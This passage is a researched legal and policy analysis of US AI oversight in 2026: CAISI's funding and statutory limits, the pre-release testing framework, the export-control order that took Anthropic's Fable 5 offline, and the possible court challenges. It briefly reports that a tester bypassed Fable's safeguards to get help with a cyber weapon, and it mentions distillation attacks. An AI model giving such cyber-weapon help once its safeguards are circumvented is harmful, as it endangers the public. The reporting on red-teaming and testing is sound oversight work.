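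NIST can work jointly with companies under the law on cooperative research and development agreements (15 U.S.C. 3710a), which Congress passed in 1980 and extended to federal laboratories' dealings with industry in 1986. A laboratory may share staff, equipment and data with a partner and accept the partner's money, but it may not give the partner money. Officials must protect the partner's trade secrets and can keep some results confidential for up to five years. According to NIST, CAISI has signed one of these agreements with the non-profit OpenMined.

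A Commerce Secretary may arrange her own department's staff, but founding a new agency is harder. The Constitution leaves it to Congress to establish federal offices, and only Congress can give a body its own budget and powers over the public. Richard Nixon was able to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 by sending Congress a reorganisation plan, because an Act then let such plans take effect unless either house objected. That power expired in 1984, so a president who wanted an agency to license AI developers would now need Congress to pass an Act.

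### What NIST's money may pay for

NIST pays for CAISI out of its research budget, which was $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement accompanying the appropriation, in which lawmakers directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to CAISI.

Since 1809, federal law has required agencies to spend each appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it (31 U.S.C. 1301). NIST's research money can pay for testing models because Congress has made AI measurement part of NIST's work. It could not pay for inspectors to police developers, since no Act gives NIST that job.

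The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or to sign a contract before Congress has appropriated the money. If NIST's research account had only $2 million left in August, an official who signed a $3 million contract for computing time for CAISI would break the law, however urgent the tests. A wilful breach is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but prosecutions are practically unknown, and officials face discipline instead.

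The Act also stops agencies from accepting volunteers' labour except in emergencies. This could prevent a developer from lending CAISI engineers free of charge, but the law on cooperative research expressly lets laboratories accept a partner's staff.

The Act is most disruptive when funding lapses. The stopgap funding Act of September 2026 runs until 11 December. If Congress provides no further funding, most of CAISI's staff will have to stop work after that date, even if they are willing to work unpaid. NIST could keep some of them working to protect life or property from an imminent threat. That exception might cover a dangerous incident, but it would hardly cover routine tests of a new model.

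### The one-year rule of 1944

Bodies that the executive creates for itself face a further limit. Under 31 USC 1347, an agency that has existed for more than a year may not pay its expenses from general funds without "a specific appropriation or specific authorization by law".

Congress passed the rule because of a dispute over racial discrimination. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt created a Fair Employment Practice Committee by executive order to investigate discrimination against black workers and others in the defence industries. He funded it with emergency money that Congress had given him for broad purposes, so its opponents never had a chance to vote on it. In 1944 Senator Richard Russell of Georgia, a segregationist, attached the one-year rule to a spending bill, and Roosevelt then had to ask Congress to fund the committee. Congress gave it $500,000 for the following year. The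 year after, Congress gave it $250,000 on condition that it shut down, and it closed in 1946.

Russell wanted to weaken a civil rights body, but he drafted the rule in general terms. The original wording, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 358* (1944), covered any "agency or instrumentality", including those established by executive order. Congress later shortened the phrase to "agency". According to the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*, it did so to match a general definition elsewhere in the same title, which still includes instrumentalities. A body is therefore not exempt from the rule just because it lacks the formal status of an agency.

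Even so, CAISI probably falls outside the rule. It is a unit of NIST, which has its own appropriation every year, and its staff do work that Congress assigned to NIST in 2020. If every named centre within a laboratory counted as a separate agency, hundreds of federal offices would need their own line in an Act. The opposing argument is that CAISI has its own director, mission and agreements with companies, and that Raimondo set it up as something new.

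If the rule did apply, the year would have ended in November 2024, and changing the centre's name would not have restarted it. NIST would then have to show that Congress had specifically funded or authorised CAISI. The explanatory statement names CAISI, so lawmakers knew about the centre and wanted NIST to support it. But the statement is not part of the Act, and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held that such directions do not legally bind an agency that has received a lump sum. A strict auditor could therefore find the funding too vague to meet the requirement. A developer that had volunteered its model would struggle to challenge the funding in court, because CAISI's spending does not harm the developer.

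The answer could change if the White House took over the centre. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If the three worked for those offices while NIST paid their salaries, the 1809 rule might require the White House to reimburse NIST. If the whole centre moved, it would look much more like the committee Russell had in mind, because it would be under White House control and funded with money Congress had appropriated for something else.

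### Questionnaires and the Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act limits CAISI's freedom to send the same questions to a large group of companies, even if answering is voluntary. The Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons, including companies. It also protects companies from penalties when a federal demand lacks a valid control number.

An agency in that position must publish its plan and take comments for 60 days. It then sends the questionnaire to the White House budget office, which invites further comments and has up to 60 days to decide. The process takes about four months, plus the time officials need to draft the questions and deal with objections. Approval lasts up to three years.

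Suppose CAISI wants to know how much training compute each developer used for its latest model. It sends a one-page questionnaire to nine developers, just under the limit, and six months later sends the same page to three more. The budget office's regulations count everyone who receives the questions within twelve months, so the total is twelve and CAISI needed approval.

Even a request to nine companies may count as a request to ten or more. Under the same regulations, a request to all or a substantial majority of an industry is presumed to involve at least ten persons, whatever the actual number. Commerce estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded Biden's thresholds. The regulations also count separately incorporated affiliates that are likely to receive the questions from their parent company, so if Google forwarded the questions to DeepMind's British company, nine recipients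 could become ten.

| What CAISI does within twelve months | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|
| Sends the same questions to nine of 15 developers | Probably not, unless nine is a "substantial majority" |
| Sends the same questions to nine developers that make up the whole industry | Presumably yes |
| Sends them to nine developers, then to three more | Yes |
| Sends them to twelve developers at once | Yes |
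| Discusses different questions with each developer about its own models | No |
| Publishes a general request for comments | No |

CAISI can most easily avoid the Act's requirements by talking to companies individually, as it already does with those whose models it tests. But each company may describe its compute differently. One might count reinforcement learning while another leaves it out, and a standard questionnaire would prevent this inconsistency. The Act therefore hinders testing only slightly but would seriously delay any voluntary compute-reporting scheme.

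### The testing agreements

The institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, which gave CAISI agreements with five major American developers.

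NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before public release, continue testing them afterward and do joint research with the developers. Companies often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

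In return, developers get expert testing, a single point of contact in the government, and some influence over the standards that CAISI helps to write. CAISI has no power to approve or block a release, so developers do not get a licence.

A developer that withdrew would not break any statute. NIST has not published the terms on which either side can end the May agreements, but cooperative research agreements commonly allow a party to leave with written notice. CAISI could not fine the company or seize its next model. It could keep the results it already had, and officials would still have to protect any trade secrets they had learned.

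CAISI could also keep testing whatever the company released. It has evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, without needing an agreement with their developers. For a closed model, it could buy access as an ordinary customer. But it would see the model only after release, which is too late to warn the developer about a dangerous ability, and with safeguards in place that make such an ability harder to find.

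The stronger reasons to stay are commercial and political. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. A company that wants federal customers will be reluctant to refuse testing. A June 2026 executive order added a wider voluntary framework for early access.

### A centre without a permanent director

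The government has been a less steady partner than the companies. In April 2026 it hired a new director for CAISI and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead CAISI for the time being. He still held both jobs in November.

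Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political appointees might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought closeness to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since the Commerce Secretary can let the centre report to the White House and can later end the arrangement.

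By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre still publishes other material. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The guidance is useful to other testers, but it does not show the public how any particular model performed.

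### Bills to put CAISI into law

Members of both parties have proposed to authorise the centre by statute. In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. An earlier version cleared the Senate commerce committee in 2024, as MeriTalk noted, but went no further. The new version would also extend through 2035 NIST's special authority to hire technical experts, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

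The House bill is more detailed. The June text of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign models, and define which "frontier systems" its work covers. It would have no power to make or enforce rules, and the section creating it would expire after five years.

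The House science committee approved the bill unanimously that month. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the existing ceiling. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially recruited experts. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

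Supporters want an Act mainly to give the centre money and permanence. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) that NIST has unmatched influence over international standards but too few resources. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Kratsios told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. An Act would also remove any doubt under the one-year rule and prevent a later secretary from simply closing the centre.

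The House bill would do less for the centre's independence. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the director dismissed in April could have lost his job just as quickly under the bill.

The bill's confidentiality rules are harder to judge. They would bar federal and state governments from using information that a developer gave CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. Engineers might speak more freely as a result, which is also why some in Britain want to keep AISI separate from a regulator. But if a company told CAISI that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, a regulator would have to establish the danger from other evidence before acting on it.

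Some critics object that a statute for voluntary testing would leave the main weakness in place. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory review before release. His bill with the Republican Mike Lawler, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models for 30 days, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. The bill would give the most consequential testing to an intelligence agency, which has more secrecy and security expertise than CAISI but less experience working openly with industry.

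CAISI's future has also become tied to a dispute over state laws. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft, would establish CAISI in statute and block many state AI laws for three years. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre and have it certify private auditors, whom large developers would have to hire. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

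In July the two sponsors introduced part of their plan as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since proposed to let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That may win over Democrats, but it removes much of what the technology companies wanted a federal law to do.

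None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped the House would pass the summer's AI bill, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI, before Democrats take control on 3 January 2027. Bills still pending on that date lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

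## The 2026 US testing framework and the export-control order against Anthropic

CAISI tests unreleased models only when developers choose to share them, and it cannot stop a release. In June 2026 President Trump told his officials to design a wider voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models worldwide. Congress had not voted on either step. The scheme rests on the President's authority over his officials, while Lutnick relied on a repurposed statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

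### The executive order of 2 June

Trump started the scheme with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing "covered frontier models" with the government. The NSA's director would use the classified process to decide which models are covered.

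Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the limit applies only to the time before the trusted partners get the model. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

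Biden's reporting duty depended on training compute, which developers can calculate themselves. Trump's scheme instead depends on a model's capabilities, as scored by a secret test, so developers cannot work out the result on their own.

The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section containing this statement as authority for a licence, but a later section expressly preserves their powers under Acts of Congress. The order creates no rights enforceable in court. Ten days later, when Lutnick demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence, he departed from the order's policy but did not breach its terms.

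A president does not need a new statute to tell agencies to run a voluntary scheme, provided the work falls within their existing functions. Trump's order provided no money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from funds Congress has already granted for those functions. The order also gave officials no power to compel developers to take part.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials took invited companies through the final version. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Microsoft was among them.

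People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, companies must limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. This lets officials test the safeguards customers will encounter, but leaves developers little time to fix a serious problem before launch.

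A small developer that officials did not invite is unlikely to know whether its next model is covered or what it would be agreeing to. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that such companies would stay out of the framework for that reason. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

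On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, its terms, its participants and its legal basis. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

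The government did supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. It lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared to receive a model early. These date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework existed.

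The last record, a draft of the executive order from 24 May, is the only one the government has identified on legal authority. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government is withholding the draft as privileged and the framework under an exemption for classified information, although a White House official had implied to reporters in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone requests it if they follow stricter procedures, so the change does not settle the case. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

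The missing terms matter more than the missing legal basis, because a company cannot judge how free it is to refuse a request if it does not know the consequences of refusing.

Even voluntary cooperation can depend on Congress. Trump's order also created a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, through which companies and agencies share newly found software flaws. Protect Democracy says the clearinghouse's information sharing depends on a 2015 Act that protects companies from liability for sharing such information. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. The Senate's version of the September stopgap funding Act extended them to 11 December, so they probably expire then. Protect Democracy also points out that the protections shield participants from lawsuits but do not authorise the government to run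 the clearinghouse.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a counterpart with fewer safeguards, to selected users when it received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

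Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone, including the American customers whom Lutnick's letter did not cover. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but called the decision a misunderstanding.

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a working cyber weapon. News reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic's staff, the US government, the British institute and private testers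 had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release.

Lutnick gave yet another explanation, citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not say what evidence he had, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government had found a serious danger or had overreacted to a routine flaw.

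On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, he announced that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that only approved American organisations would have Mythos 5. After nineteen days, the government had obtained a reporting commitment from a frontier developer without passing a reporting law.

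### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to offer the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

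OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process should become the "long-term default" but regarded it as the best way to reach wider release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, though no statute required OpenAI to wait for that clearance.

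### How a letter can bind one company

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also ran Biden's survey of AI developers, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and technology. Most American products fall under the regulations, but companies can usually export them without a licence unless they are on a control list or are going to a restricted country, user or use.

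The bureau uses an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, and the requirement binds the company at once. The bureau does not have to publish the letter or invite comments, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the ordinary rules on making regulations. A wilful breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. By comparison, the maximum prison sentence for ignoring Biden's reporting demand was one year.

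Commerce has often used these letters for computer chips, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and they often come before a public rule. In August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. That October, Commerce published a general rule that other manufacturers could read and follow. It published nothing comparable after the letter to Anthropic, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the episode never appeared in the Federal Register.

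Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by telling a person that a licence is required, which supports Lutnick on procedure. However, the controls must apply to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported. If no earlier process had identified this kind of model, the first ground looks weak.

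Kessler's answer makes more sense for the second ground, rule 744.22(b) of the regulations. This rule lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign national, and Mayer Brown calls such a broad use of the rule unprecedented.

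The government can defend the order's breadth by pointing out that the rule covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore, so a licence requirement for Singapore might be reasonable. The same requirement is much harder to justify for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office without some evidence about that person or office.

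### Whether answering a query is an export

Both grounds also require an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Suppose an engineer in Paris asks Fable to find a bug in some code. Her question travels to a server in the United States, where the model processes it and returns text. The model's weights never leave the server. The main objection to Lutnick's letter is that Anthropic has sold her a service and exported nothing that the regulations control.

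The regulations also treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule excludes American citizens and permanent residents. The table compares Lutnick's approach with the usual understanding of the rules before June 2026.

| Event | An export on the earlier understanding? | Covered by Lutnick's letter? |
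|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in France | Probably | Yes |
| A French employee in San Francisco opens the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Yes |
| A customer in Paris sends the model a question | No | Yes |
| A French student in Boston sends the model a question | No | Yes |

Commerce had encouraged the narrower understanding. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule distinguished an actual release of technology from theoretical or potential access to it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought the existing Act did not cover it.

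None of this is conclusive. An agency can change its advice, and courts give little weight to a later bill when they interpret an older Act. The government could also argue that remote access reveals more of an AI model than it does of ordinary software, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using this technique, called distillation. The Harvard essay answers this argument with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

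That comparison works better for the student in Boston than for the customer in Paris, because sending object code abroad can be an ordinary export. The stronger reply in the customer's case is that Anthropic sends her no part of the model in any form.

The government's best argument is that the model's answer is the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool and sent them to a user in Moscow, Anthropic would have sent that kind of information abroad. This theory avoids the question of whether giving someone access to the model counts as releasing it, since the user plainly receives the answer.

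But most answers, such as a soup recipe, are not controlled technology. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Anthropic and Sacks disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter also required a licence for the models themselves, without identifying any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help someone develop.

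Commerce had a narrower option under the 2018 Act, which also lets it regulate some services that Americans provide to foreign military intelligence bodies, even when the Americans export nothing. It could have forbidden Anthropic to serve those bodies in the listed countries and required reasonable checks on suspicious accounts. That approach would have been much easier to defend in court but would have depended on Anthropic spotting users who hide their identity.

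If Lutnick's reading is right, it applies well beyond two models. Mayer Brown warns that a company could face the same demand if it offers any AI-driven cloud product to foreigners or employs foreign engineers to maintain one.

### Limits on judicial review

A company that disputes a federal agency's authority usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions as well as unlawful ones. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from that review. A challenger can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, but the second argument is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company from Xinjiang challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it because the company had not shown a clear breach of the statute.

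The Supreme Court was similarly strict in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), where it called a claim that an agency acted beyond its powers "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt. A challenger must usually identify a specific prohibition that the agency ignored. The export argument against Lutnick's letter is good, but it depends on the meaning of "release", and a judge could find the statute unclear without finding that the letter ignored a specific prohibition. The major questions doctrine would help a challenger if a court applied it to a claimed power over every foreign user of a major AI service.

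Anthropic complied and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued. The company filed in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

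Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government had a strong argument that there was nothing left to decide. A court can still hear such a case if the government might do the same thing again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials could not end a man's lawsuit over his placement on the no-fly list merely by taking him off it. Legion could make a similar argument, but it would have to show a real prospect of another order affecting it.

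### Free-speech claims

Export controls can also be challenged under the First Amendment, because Congress's decision to exempt them from the Administrative Procedure Act does not by itself bar constitutional claims. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, which required a licence under the export rules of the time. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

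People write and read source code, whereas model weights are billions of numbers produced by training. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court had to rule promptly. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and offered no similar protections.

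Users have a claim too, since people use a chatbot to write and to find information. Legion argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from some emergency controls. But the Export Control Reform Act lacks the same limit, according to the Harvard essay. The government would also argue that it was controlling a dangerous capability, regardless of anyone's opinions. That argument would be fairly strong if the government had evidence of danger.

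A claim of retaliation would depend on motive. Before the June letter, Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after a dispute about military uses of its models. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The court later ruled for Anthropic, describing the government's record as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law.

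Those cases make it easier to suspect that the export order was retaliatory. So does a post by the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, who presented the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But the cases concern different officials and statutes, and they do not prove that Lutnick shared the motive. His quick withdrawal of the controls fits his security explanation at least as well as it fits retaliation.

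### When a request becomes compulsory

The government never ordered OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had no order to challenge. The Supreme Court dealt with informal pressure of this kind in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the NRA's claim to proceed, holding that officials may try to persuade people but may not use threats to make a private company suppress speech for them.

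The test is whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered the official's words and tone, her authority over the company, how the company understood her, and whether she mentioned consequences. It treated her authority as important but no single factor as decisive.

The evidence on these factors is mixed for OpenAI. The request was apparently polite, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. The two White House offices that made the request could not themselves impose a licence, but the Commerce Department could, and it had used that power against OpenAI's closest competitor two weeks earlier. Altman's comment and OpenAI's objection to a permanent process suggest that it complied reluctantly, though a company may do so for commercial or public-spirited reasons.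 A court would want to see the emails and hear what officials said by phone.

Even clear pressure might not satisfy *Vullo*, because the government seems to have wanted to limit a cyber risk, not to suppress an opinion. The case would apply more directly if officials made early clearance depend on how a model answers political questions. Damages would also be hard to obtain. When the NRA's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune.

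Even without a speech claim, a developer could argue that the framework had become an unlawful regulation. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington held that guidance can be binding in practice if an agency treats it as binding. The framework does not rest on the Export Control Reform Act, so that Act's bar on ordinary judicial review would not obviously protect it. If Commerce routinely sent licence demands to developers that declined the 30-day review but not to others, a judge could find that the review was compulsory in practice. One letter to Anthropic, which had already let the government test Fable, does not establish such a pattern.

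### The dispute over licensing

Critics from different political camps call the combined result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that although no single step creates such a system, officials now influence when a model is released, who gets it first and what standards it must meet. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor it was a "de facto licensing regime". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic who had predicted involuntary preapproval when Trump signed the order saw the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation.

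"Licensing" literally describes the Fable episode, since Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners. Applying the word to GPT-5.6 is a reasonable inference, because OpenAI held back a finished product at the government's request and released it widely after the government agreed. Under a formal licensing system, OpenAI would at least have known what it had to prove and how long officials could take. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. British testers had temporarily lost early access by then.

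The government's defence is that a dangerous model can do harm before Congress has held a hearing. A senior official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls. If a tester had obtained a working cyber weapon from a public service, few people would want officials to wait for legislation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

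Urgency can justify issuing a temporary order on a Friday evening and giving the reasons later, but it does not explain why the administration still had not published criteria for such orders months after Fable returned, or why it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Urgency is also a weaker argument for delaying GPT-5.6, which had not yet reached the public.

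The Atlantic Council's essay proposes checks that would still let the government act quickly. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Commerce would enforce restrictions only after a written finding by CAISI. That could make companies less candid with CAISI, so the essay recommends that the criteria for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

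Under those rules, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June, and the order would have ended before the 30-day limit. But members of Congress would have seen his evidence by the following Sunday evening or soon after, while the models were still offline.

Several bills address parts of the problem. The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set rules for intervention. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, would do most to strengthen his legal position. It would let Commerce control remote access to items covered by the export regulations, removing much of the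 argument about the engineer in Paris. The engineer's supplier would still have few ways to challenge another such letter unless Congress also amended the limits on judicial review.

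## The European AI Office, created before the AI Act

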